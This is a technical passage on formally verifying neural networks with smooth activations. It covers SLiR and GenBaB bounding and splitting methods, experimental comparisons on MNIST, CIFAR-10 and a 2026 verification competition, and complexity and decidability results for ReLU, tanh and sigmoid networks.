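Chevalier and colleagues tested α-sig only on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform on trained classifiers. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the task was to find a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. Both α-sig and α-CROWN took 300 gradient steps.

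When all networks had the same large spread of weights, α-sig gave bounds that were 0.09% to 1.26% better for every network with at least 50 neurons per layer. For smaller networks, its bounds ranged from 33% worse to 28% better. In another experiment with progressively smaller weights, its bounds were up to 9.6% worse on networks with 50 neurons per layer and up to 32% worse on smaller ones.

A plausible cause of these losses is that α-sig kept the l and u from interval arithmetic, whereas α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Chevalier and colleagues conclude that even the best lines are of limited use if the intervals are too wide. Over an unbounded interval, the only valid lines are horizontal.

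The advantage of α-sig was that it ran between 8 and 360 times faster. It took 0.10 seconds instead of 37.4 on networks with five neurons per layer, and 10 seconds instead of 83 on those with 1,000. Part of this difference is probably because α-sig doesn't improve l and u.

### SLiR: fix the slope, then shift the line

The formula for α-sig applies only to sigmoid, and other activations would need their own derivations. Kern and colleagues avoid this with a method called SLiR, which works for any slope and almost any activation f. To get an upper line with slope m, it computes

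b(m) = the largest value of f(z) − mz for z between l and u,

and uses mz + b(m). The line is valid by construction, because b(m) is at least f(z) − mz everywhere on the interval. No smaller intercept would be valid. For a lower line, SLiR uses the smallest value instead.

The largest value occurs either at an endpoint or where the slope of f equals m. For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(z), so the only candidates inside the interval are z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). On [−1, 1] with m = ½, the verifier evaluates tanh(z) − z/2 at four points:

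| z | −1 | −0.881 | 0.881 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) − z/2 | −0.262 | −0.266 | 0.266 | 0.262 |

The upper line is therefore z/2 + 0.266 and the lower line is z/2 − 0.266. The first example used this lower line to prove the property.

Although SLiR produces a valid line for every slope, some slopes are never worth using. With m = 1, the upper line on [−1, 1] is z + 0.238. The line 0.816z + 0.055 meets it at z = −1 and is lower everywhere else. Kern and colleagues prove that slopes outside the range found on the hull's edge always give a line that another valid line beats in this way. They therefore restrict the search to this range. Instead of cutting off slopes that leave it, they express each slope as a smooth function of an unrestricted parameter θ:

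m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·sigmoid(θ).

Gradient steps on θ then cannot move the slopes out of the range. Using the narrower range and adjusting θ instead of the slopes both helped in a test on MNIST. For the LogLog activation, 1 − exp(−eᶻ), SLiR verified 32 images with both measures, 25 with a wider range of slopes, and 24 when it adjusted the slopes directly.

For tanh and sigmoid themselves, SLiR brings almost no gain over α-CROWN. Kern and colleagues tested both on MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images and ε = 8/255:

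| Activation | α-CROWN, starting lines | α-CROWN, after search | SLiR, starting lines | SLiR, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| tanh | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |

SLiR starts from lines that leave a small area between them, and these were better than α-CROWN's starting lines, especially for tanh. After both methods had adjusted their slopes, the number of images they verified differed by one. SLiR took about 1.4 times as long as α-CROWN for tanh and 1.6 times as long for sigmoid. Adjusting the slopes mattered more than the choice of method, since it doubled the number of tanh images that α-CROWN could verify.

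### GELU and other activations

Many modern networks use activations that are not S-shaped. GELU, used in GPT and BERT, is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. It curves upwards between −√2 and √2 and downwards outside this interval, so the rules for S-shaped curves do not carry over directly. There is also no simple formula for the points where its slope has a given value.

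For such functions, SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise-linear functions, then shifts its lines to bound these functions instead of the curve itself. Proving that the enclosure contains the curve is the slow part, but SLiR does it only once, before the slope search begins. To find the intercept for a new slope, it then only has to compare values at the ends of the linear pieces.

The proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number that the function's steepness never exceeds. If the function equals v at some point, then at a distance d it is at least v − Ld. Several sample points give a sawtooth-shaped lower limit. The method repeatedly evaluates the function at the point where this limit is lowest, which raises the limit there, until the limit is close enough to the function. A mirrored calculation gives the upper limit.

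This takes far less code than writing separate rules for each function. For the activations that both tools support, SLiR needs 154 lines and α-CROWN needs 1,340.

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times more properties than earlier methods. This figure comes from one MNIST network with the LiSHT activation, z·tanh(z). SLiR verified 86 of 100 images, compared with 11 for the best earlier method, which prepares its lines in advance from examples. The next table compares SLiR with the best earlier method for each activation, using 100 images per network and ε = 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Swish is another name for SiLU, z·sigmoid(z). Mish is z·tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)), and AtanSq is arctan(z)² − z.

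| Activation | MNIST, best earlier method | MNIST, SLiR | MNIST, no attack found | CIFAR-10, best earlier method | CIFAR-10, SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 11 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Mish | 28 | 66 | 92 | 19 | 20 |
| AtanSq | 16 | 25 | 88 | 14 | 16 |
| LogLog | 24 | 32 | 85 | 27 | 28 |
| GELU | 73 | 75 | 92 | 20 | 21 |
| Swish | 76 | 76 | 86 | 24 | 23 |

The large gains occur where the competing methods were weak. SOL, an earlier method that samples the activation to find nearly optimal lines, supports only three of these six functions, GELU, Swish and LogLog. On those three, SLiR verified between zero and eight more MNIST images than SOL. For LiSHT, the only competitors were the example-based method, which falls back on interval arithmetic outside its prepared ranges, and α-CROWN, which verified nine images. α-CROWN breaks functions for which it has no special rule into simpler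 operations and relaxes each one separately, which loses the connection between the two factors of z·tanh(z).

Most of the gain for LiSHT also came before any search. SLiR's starting lines verified 81 images, taking 950 seconds for the whole set. Adjusting the slopes verified five more and raised the total time to 6,940 seconds. On CIFAR-10, no method verified any LiSHT images, although attacks found no counterexample for 56 of them.

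## Splitting the range of a smooth activation

On a wide interval, even the best pair of lines leaves a gap around the curve. A verifier can narrow this gap by splitting the interval and choosing new lines on each piece. Unlike ReLU, tanh and sigmoid have no corner, so the verifier also has to choose where to split.

### How fast the error falls

For the cancelling network y = s(x) − s(x) from earlier, the error in the relaxed minimum equals the largest vertical gap. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier divides this range into equal pieces and recomputes l and u on each. With the convex hull at both neurons, the largest errors are:

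| Pieces | Width of each | Error with ReLU | Error with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 4 | ½ | 0 | 0.023 |
| 8 | ¼ | 0 | 0.0060 |
| 16 | ⅛ | 0 | 0.0015 |

The first split removes all of the ReLU error but only a quarter of the tanh error. No other first split does better for tanh, because one piece always contains [−1, 0] or [0, 1], and the hull on a larger interval contains the hull on a smaller one.

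After that, the tanh error falls faster. Each piece now curves in only one direction, and its gap is at most Mw²/8, where w is its width and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Halving the width divides this bound by four. The actual error falls by a factor of 3.5, then 3.9, then almost exactly 4, but it never reaches zero.

### How many pieces a given accuracy needs

The gap is at most g if each piece is no wider than √(8g/M). For tanh, M is about 0.77, so an interval of length W needs about 0.31·W/√g equal pieces. If the interval crosses zero, zero must be one of the boundaries. A gap one tenth the size takes about 3.2 times as many pieces. On [−1, 1], 20 pieces bring the gap below 0.001 and 64 bring it below 0.0001.

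On wide intervals, equal pieces use more pieces than necessary because tanh is almost flat far from zero. If the pieces are narrower where the curvature is higher, the number needed for a gap of g is roughly the integral of √(|σ''|/(8g)) over the interval. For tanh, this integral is about 1.2/√g even over the whole real line. About 38 such pieces are enough for a gap of 0.001 on any interval, while equal pieces on [−5, 5] would need about 100.

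Proving a property often takes far fewer. In the previous section's example, y = tanh(x) − x/2 + 0.3 has a true minimum of 0.034 for x between −1 and 1, but the lower line of least area gave a bound of −0.071. Suppose the verifier keeps using lines of least area and splits instead:

- On [0, 1], the bound is 0.3.
- On [−1, 0], it is −0.055, so the verifier splits again at −½.
- On [−½, 0], it is 0.070.
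- On [−1, −½], it is 0.016.

Three pieces prove that y is positive. The overall bound is still 0.018 too low, but only its sign matters.

### Why the search ends when the true margin is not zero

The same reasoning works for a whole network. Suppose the verifier has split the neurons until no gap exceeds g. If we run the network on the input from the linear program's solution on one piece, the network's pre-activations in the first hidden layer match the program's, so the outputs of that layer differ by at most g. If the absolute weights into each neuron of the next layer add up to at most S, the pre-activations there differ by at most Sg. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the outputs differ by at most Sg + g. Repeating this argument up to the last layer shows that the program's margin differs from the network's by at most Kg, where K depends only on the weights.

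Let m be the true minimum margin. If m is positive, every bound is at least m − Kg, so all are positive once g is below m/K. If m is negative, the lowest bound is at most m, and running the network on the input that attains it gives a margin of at most m + Kg. Once g is below |m|/K, that margin is negative and the input is a counterexample. In both cases, finitely many splits are enough, as long as the verifier eventually splits every neuron whose gap stays large.

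The search can run forever only if the true minimum is exactly zero. The general branch-and-bound loop that Bunel and colleagues describe for piecewise-linear networks also stops when the lowest margin found so far and the lowest remaining bound differ by less than a set tolerance. For a tanh network, the two eventually come within Kg of each other, so the loop ends even when the minimum is zero, but it leaves the sign undecided.

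Splitting is guaranteed to end, but not quickly. If S is 10 and the absolute weights into the margin also add up to 10, a network with two hidden layers has K = 110. A true margin of 0.1 then requires a gap below 0.0009, so the pieces must be less than 0.1 wide at every neuron. If n neurons have k pieces each, there are up to kⁿ combinations, compared with 2ⁿ for ReLU. A practical verifier therefore has to find the few splits needed for the proof.

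### Choosing where to split

Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for general nonlinear functions that is now part of the α,β-CROWN verifier. GenBaB picks a neuron and splits its interval [l, u] at a point p, creating one subproblem with the interval [l, p] and one with [p, u]. It adds the split as a constraint with its own weight, as *Beta-CROWN* does for ReLU, and computes new bounds. To save time, it updates l and u only for the neuron it has split.

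The midpoint of the interval can be a poor choice for p. On [0, 5], the tightest pair of upper and lower lines around tanh encloses an area of 2.43. Splitting at the midpoint, 2.5, reduces the total area over the two pieces to 0.90, but splitting at 1.4 reduces it to 0.42. The midpoint does worse because it leaves most of the bend in the left piece.

GenBaB chooses the split point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both pieces. This point depends only on the function, l and u, so GenBaB calculates it in advance. For functions of one variable, it stores the results in a table for pairs of l and u between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During verification, it looks up the closest pair, and it splits at the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Rounding l and u is safe because any point between their true values gives a valid split.

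Preparing the table takes 49 seconds for sigmoid and 55 seconds for tanh, and the table takes up 4 megabytes. The verifier can reuse it for every input to the network.

As with the choice of lines, a small area does not guarantee a good bound. On [−1, 1], a split near 0.6 or −0.6 gives the smallest total area, 0.151, compared with 0.163 for a split at zero. But a split at 0.6 leaves the piece [−1, 0.6], whose hull still has a largest gap of 0.109. For two copies that cancel, that split does not reduce the error on the left piece, while a split at zero reduces the error to 0.082.

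GenBaB can also split the inputs of products, which occur in transformers and in LSTMs, a type of network that processes sequences. Two planes bound a product from below and two from above. The largest gap between the lower and upper bounds is half the product of the widths of the two input ranges, so halving one range halves the gap. If several operations use the same value, one split narrows the interval for all of them. In an LSTM, the same stored value enters both a multiplication and a tanh.

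### Choosing which neuron to split

Computing the real bound for every split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Before the first split, the verifier finds linear bounds on each pre-activation z in terms of the network's input, and GenBaB stores them. Splitting a neuron changes only the relaxation of the operations that use its z, so for each branch GenBaB recalculates the coefficient of z and the constant term, replaces z with its stored bound, and evaluates the result over the input box. Shi and colleagues call this rule Bound Propagation with Shortcuts because it skips the layers between the neuron and the input.

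In the example y = tanh(x) − x/2 + 0.3, z is the input itself. For a split at zero, the lower lines of least area are 0.786z − 0.069 on the left branch and 0.762z on the right. Replacing z with x and minimising over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives estimates of −0.055 and 0.038. Minimising over each branch's own range gives bounds of −0.055 and 0.3. The estimate for the right branch is too low because the minimisation includes negative x, but it has the correct sign.

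BaBSR, the older rule for ReLU neurons, stops the calculation one layer before the split neuron and ignores the remaining coefficients. This makes it less precise, which matters for smooth activations.

### What splitting adds in practice

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks, using ε = 1/255 for both training and verification. For each network, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which PGD found a counterexample, then tested 100 of the remaining images with a time limit of 300 seconds per image. The next table shows how many images each version verified. "Basic splitting" uses a generalised BaBSR rule and always splits at the midpoint.

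| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With the shortcut rule | With stored split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

For sigmoid and tanh, most of the gain comes from choosing the right neuron to split. The stored split points never add more than one image. This is plausible if most intervals are narrow, since on [0, 1] the best split point for tanh is about 0.53 and leaves almost the same area as the midpoint. The split point matters more for GELU, where the stored points add three to eight images. The gain from splitting is largest for sine, which can bend several times within one interval.

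Splitting also helped at larger ε. At ε = 8/255, the number of verified images rose from 16 to 37 for a 4 × 100 sigmoid network and from 11 to 19 for a tanh network of the same size.

The results on MNIST are more modest. The MNIST networks come from earlier studies, and Shi and colleagues used the first 100 test images without filtering out the easy ones. VeriNet also splits sigmoid and tanh neurons, but it relies on a commercial linear programming solver. Shi and colleagues had no solver licence for larger models, so two of VeriNet's entries are missing.

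| Network | ε | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
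| tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Across the eight networks, splitting raised the number of verified images from 553 to 585. PGD found no counterexample for 766 images, so splitting settled about 15% of the cases that were still open. It added nothing on two networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds there are too loose for splitting to help, possibly because these networks had no robustness training. The tanh results also show the importance of the initial bounds, since VeriNet with splitting verified fewer than half as many images as α,β-CROWN without it.

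The table omits one earlier result because it cannot be entirely correct. A 2022 extension of the Marabou verifier, which refines its relaxation wherever it finds a false counterexample, reportedly verified 96 images on the 9 × 100 sigmoid network. But PGD attacks show that a sound verifier could verify at most 92.

### Splitting ReLUs and smooth functions in the same network

These counts do not show whether tanh networks are harder to verify than ReLU networks. The CIFAR-10 images differ between networks because the filtering depends on the network, and so do the values of ε on MNIST. The experiments also do not compare any tanh network with a ReLU network of the same size, training and accuracy.

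But Shi and colleagues did test five networks that contain both kinds of function. Four are small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, which use ReLU along with products, divisions and exponentials. The fifth comes from ML4ACOPF, a benchmark in which a network produces an operating plan for power plants and the verifier checks whether the plan violates physical constraints. This network contains ReLU, sigmoid, sine, products and squares. The two versions of splitting below use the same rule for choosing neurons.

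| Network | No splitting | Only ReLUs split | All functions split | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| ML4ACOPF | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Almost all of the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs. Splitting the other functions settles only one or two more problems per network. This is probably because ε is only 1/255 for the transformers, which makes many intervals narrow. On a narrow interval, an unstable ReLU can have a much larger gap than a smooth function. The ReLUs would then cause most of the initial error, and splitting removes their error completely. On the power problem, splitting the smooth functions settled the last open case.

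### Piecewise-linear bands

Another method encloses the curve in a narrow band with straight edges and leaves the splitting to an integer programming solver. For tanh on [−1, 1], we can use a band with four pieces:

| Range of z | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −½] | 0.599z − 0.1865 | 0.599z − 0.1625 |
| [−½, 0] | 0.924z − 0.015 | 0.924z |
| [0, ½] | 0.924z | 0.924z + 0.015 |
| [½, 1] | 0.599z + 0.1625 | 0.599z + 0.1865 |

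On the right side, the band's lower edge is the chord, rounded down slightly so it never rises above the curve. The upper edge is parallel to it and high enough to clear the curve. The left side is the mirror image. The band is tallest at z = 0, where it is 0.030 high and a may lie in either of the two pieces that meet there.

To encode the band, we give each piece k a variable δₖ that is 0 or 1 and require the four variables to add up to 1. We also write z as a sum of four parts zₖ. If piece k covers the range from pₖ to qₖ, with slope mₖ and intercepts bₖ for the lower edge and dₖ for the upper edge, the constraints are:

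- pₖδₖ ≤ zₖ ≤ qₖδₖ for every k
- a ≥ the sum of mₖzₖ + bₖδₖ over all pieces
- a ≤ the sum of mₖzₖ + dₖδₖ over all pieces

If δₖ = 1, all other parts are zero, so z = zₖ and a must lie in the band on piece k. If each δₖ can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints describe the convex hull of the four pieces, just as relaxing the single δ of a ReLU gives the triangle.

For s(x) − s(x) with tanh neurons, the integer program returns a minimum of −0.030, at x = 0, while the linear program with the exact hulls returns −0.109. The solver finds the exact minimum for the band, so the remaining error comes only from the band's height. In a larger network, this error is at most K times the height, by the same argument as for splitting. A positive minimum proves the property. If the minimum is negative but the network's actual margin at the minimizing input is positive, the verifier needs a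 thinner band.

Halving the width of every piece cuts the band's thickness to about a quarter but doubles the number of binary variables. A ReLU needs only one binary variable for an exact encoding.

The SLiR method of Kern and colleagues builds similar bands for functions such as GELU but uses no binary variables. It constructs one band for the combined range of all neurons in a layer, so the amount of computation depends on the width of that range and not on the number of neurons. It makes each piece as long as a target error allows, because having fewer pieces speeds up the later search for slopes. The edges can jump where two pieces meet, as they do in the example at ½, because the band only has to contain the curve at every point.

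### From six neurons to the 2026 competition

Bunel and colleagues trace neural network verification back to a method that Zakrzewski proposed in 2001 for simple networks with one hidden layer. They list it among the approaches that require the network to be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh.

Progress on smooth networks was slow at first. Ehlers describes two early attempts as background for his own work on piecewise-linear networks. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella combined a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints with an abstraction of the network, and refined the abstraction whenever a counterexample turned out to be false. Their networks had six nodes. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues tried to verify a network that balances a pendulum, and found 26 nodes challenging even with a state-of-the-art solver that they had extended for the task.

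Current verifiers handle much larger networks with smooth parts. In the 2026 competition, the overview of networks by Ladner and colleagues lists sigmoid in four benchmarks and tanh in none. All four also contain ReLU:

- **Dist Shift** has 72 problems. A generator distorts a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier still recognises it. The combined network has between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters.
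- **ML4ACOPF** has 69 problems on nine networks, with up to 680,000 parameters.
- **NN4Sys** has 194 problems on networks that predict, for example, where a database stores a record.
- **YOLO** has 72 problems on a reduced network for detecting objects in images.

Another benchmark has 200 problems on two small vision transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed it, removed the problems that a CROWN-like method could easily solve and most of the problems that had counterexamples.

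The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. Of these three tools, only α,β-CROWN's description mentions splitting general nonlinear functions. The total covers 24 benchmarks, most of which have no sigmoid, and the best tool on each gets 100 points even if it doesn't solve every problem. The total therefore does not show how many sigmoid problems remain unsolved.

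Some benchmark designers avoid smooth functions. For a benchmark on the stability of a flying drone, the α,β-CROWN team trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the drone's motion, so that ReLU is the only nonlinear function left. A proof about the approximate motion holds for the original equations only if the verifier also accounts for the approximation error.

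## What can be decided exactly for each kind of activation

Given enough time, splitting decides every property of a ReLU network. For a tanh network, it decides every property whose smallest margin is not exactly zero. These results don't show how long any algorithm must take in the worst case, or whether another method could decide properties whose smallest margin is zero when the activation is smooth.

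### A short certificate for ReLU networks

Complexity theorists usually state verification as a search for a counterexample. They take a network with rational weights and linear inequalities that define the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, and ask whether any allowed input gives a bad output. For robustness, an output is bad if its margin is zero or negative. The problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is information that lets a computer confirm the answer in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every problem in NP.

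The obvious certificate is a counterexample, which Katz and colleagues used in *Reluplex* to argue that ReLU verification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a gap in this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not show that, when counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to write down.

Sälzer and Lange use the list of phases as the certificate instead. The list selects one of up to 2ᵏ linear programs that a verifier might otherwise have to solve, and solving it confirms the answer. The proof works for every piecewise-linear activation if the certificate lists the linear piece that each neuron uses. The proof also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of such neurons has a fixed limit.

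This argument also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so if there is a counterexample, there is a short one. For the same reason, the smallest margin of a ReLU network over a box is a fraction whose denominator has at most D digits, where D is polynomial in the length of the problem's description. If this margin isn't zero, it is therefore more than 10⁻ᴰ away from zero, and a sufficiently accurate approximation determines its sign.

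### Why the ReLU problem is hard

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can translate 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three different variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. Its output y is the sum of these terms:

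- For each variable p, the term ½ − ReLU(½ − p) − ReLU(p − ½). This is the distance from p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
- For each clause, the term ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three parts. For "p or q or not r", s = p + q + (1 − r).

If some choice of values satisfies the formula, y is 0 at that input. Otherwise y is at least 1 everywhere, which we can show by rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded values violate some clause, so that clause's s is 0 after rounding. Before rounding, s was at most d, the total distance by which rounding moves the clause's three inputs. The clause therefore adds at least 1 − d to y, and its three variables add d, for a total of at least 1.

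The smallest value of y − ½ is thus either −½ or at least ½. A verifier that always found the sign of this minimum in polynomial time would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, so ReLU verification can be hard even when the margin is far from zero.

This network has only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove that this is enough to make the problem hard, and that it stays hard if all weights and biases are limited to three values (one negative, one positive and zero). They also repaired the reduction in *Reluplex*, which had allowed solutions that matched no choice of true and false values.

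*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness even for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. For networks built from formulas with m clauses, it is also NP-hard to tell a minimum of zero from one of almost m/8.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies whether a little noise in the weights makes such networks easy to verify. An adversary chooses the problem, and independent random noise then changes each weight slightly. No exact verifier can take polynomial time on average over the noise for every problem the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

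Proving robustness is the opposite question, whether every allowed input gives a good output. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that for piecewise-linear activations this question is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some robust ReLU networks have no short proof of robustness, whatever method the verifier uses.

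### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function problem

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly after finitely many steps. Tarski proved that the truth of a statement about real numbers is decidable if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether this remains true when statements can also contain the exponential function.

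Isac and colleagues connect Tarski's problem to verification. In one direction, an algorithm for the problem would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, because a question about such a network can be written as a statement about real numbers with exponentials. The equation a = sigmoid(z) is the same as (eᶻ + 1)a = eᶻ, and a = tanh(z) is the same as (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)a = eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ.

For the reverse direction, they have to express multiplication and exponentials using only linear constraints and activation functions. They allow four activations together: sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(z) + 1). A constraint can also apply an activation backwards. Requiring sigmoid(z) = x, for instance, forces z to be ln(x) − ln(1 − x). For x between 0 and 1, this gives

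sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

because the terms with 1 − x and 1 + x cancel. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is simply NLReLU(x − 1). Logarithms then give products, since ln(pq) = ln(p) + ln(q), and applying them backwards gives exponentials.

Another obstacle is that Tarski's statements can contain "for all", while a verification problem is only about whether suitable values exist. Isac and colleagues therefore use a result of Macintyre and Wilkie, who showed that it is enough to decide statements with the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of the exponential. An algorithm can rewrite any such statement so that it contains only "there exists".

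The two problems are therefore equivalent for networks that may use all four activations. The proof that decidable verification would imply a positive answer to Tarski's question depends on NLReLU, which is rare in practice, and Isac and colleagues leave removing this dependence to future work. For networks with only sigmoid or only tanh, they show just that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable.

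### Has anyone proved undecidability?

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) state in the introduction to *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* that the reachability problem for sigmoid and tanh is "in most cases undecidable", but they cite no proof. The theorem of Isac and colleagues does not support this claim, because it links verification to a problem whose decidability is still open.

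There is also reason to think tanh verification is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture, which is widely believed in number theory, is true. A proof that tanh verification is undecidable would therefore refute that conjecture. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier proof, which relies on no unproved assumption, that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

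A related problem is undecidable even for ReLU. A controller may feed a network's output back in as its next input, and the problem is to decide whether the outputs ever enter a dangerous region. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a ReLU network with four neurons per layer can run any computer program in this way, storing the program's memory in the digits of its values. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can always do. With a fixed limit, the repeated network is equivalent to one deeper ReLU network, so the problem is decidable.

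### Why zero is the difficult case

Wurm notes that with smooth activations, it may be impossible to determine which of a network's scores is largest even at a single input, because a computer cannot calculate certain sigmoidal functions exactly. Computing enough digits will reveal any difference between two scores, but no number of digits can prove that they are equal.

For example, the network y = tanh(x) − 2·sigmoid(2x) + 1 outputs 0 for every x. Evaluating it at x = 1 to 50 digits shows only that y is extremely close to zero. Here the identity tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 proves that y is exactly zero, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to recognise every such case in deeper networks. For ReLU, the limit of 10⁻ᴰ removes this difficulty.

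### Allowing a small tolerance

A verifier can avoid the problem by accepting either answer when the smallest margin is close to a threshold. Bournez and colleagues define such a version with a tolerance δ > 0. For a margin, the rules are:

- If some allowed input has a margin of at most δ, the verifier must answer "yes".
- If every allowed input has a margin above 2δ, it must answer "no".
- If the smallest margin is between these values, either answer is acceptable.

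A "no" answer proves that the network is robust, because the smallest margin must then be above δ. The network may also be robust after a "yes" answer, because the smallest margin could be as large as 2δ.

Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for many activations, including tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus and arctan. Their proof requires the activation to be continuous but not polynomial, and to have a continuous, nonzero slope at some point. Its values and a bound on its steepness over any bounded interval must also be computable in polynomial time.

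The certificate is now a rounded input. Suppose each of three layers of a tanh network can magnify a change by a factor of at most 10. Rounding the input to six decimals then changes the margin by less than 0.001, which is harmless if δ = 0.01. In general, the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The published proof instead replaces the smooth network with a ReLU network, but the lemma it cites only converts ReLU networks into smooth ones. The rounding argument does not need this replacement when the input set is a box.

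To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues start from ReLU problems with a large gap, as in the 3SAT example, and imitate the ReLU network with smooth neurons. One neuron can pass a value on almost unchanged. With tanh, tanh(hx)/h is close to x when h is small; for x = 1 and h = 0.1, it is 0.997. Two more neurons per layer approximate the ReLU. If the total error is small compared with the gap, the answer stays the same. The tolerance therefore makes the problem decidable but no easier than ReLU verification in the worst case.

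Ruan and colleagues claimed to prove that computing a network's output range to within a given error is NP-complete for activations with limited steepness, and Isac and colleagues cite this result. However, Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in the hardness proof and did not repair it.

### Activations for which exact verification is harder

For some activations, exact verification is at least as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That decision problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and presumably harder.

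A network with the activation z² can multiply, because pq = ((p + q)² − p² − q²)/2. It can therefore represent any system of polynomial equations. Some of these systems, such as x² = 2, have only irrational solutions, so there may be no input that can be written exactly as a decimal and used as a certificate. An exponential activation can also multiply, because eᵘ·eᵛ = eᵘ⁺ᵛ.

Bournez and colleagues quote these hardness results from Wurm, who assumes that the network may also contain neurons without an activation. The theorem's examples do not include tanh or sigmoid.

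| Activation | Exact verification | With a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| tanh or sigmoid | NP-hard, and decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer | NP-complete |
| ELU, arctan, Gaussian | At least as hard as the existential theory of the reals | NP-complete |
| z² and other nonlinear polynomials | Exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals | Not covered by the theorem |

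Exact verification with tanh or sigmoid is NP-hard because an exact verifier could answer the tolerant question, which is itself NP-hard, by checking whether any margin is at most 1.5δ. Stronger hardness results may also hold for these activations, but the list does not include a proof.

Nobody has shown that the existential theory of the reals is harder than NP. The theorem therefore does not prove that exact verification lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes that includes P and NP, although Bournez and colleagues draw that conclusion from these results.

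### Settling margins that are not zero

A verifier can use tolerant answers to find the exact sign of the smallest margin m, as long as m is not zero. For a given δ, it answers the tolerant question for the margin y and for y + 3δ. A "no" for y proves that m is above δ. A "yes" for y + 3δ proves that m is at most −δ, so a real counterexample exists. Otherwise, m lies between −2δ and 2δ, and the verifier halves δ and repeats the process.

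Like splitting, this procedure ends unless the margin m is 0. A margin of 10⁻⁶ takes about ten more rounds than one of 10⁻³, although each round may take exponential time.

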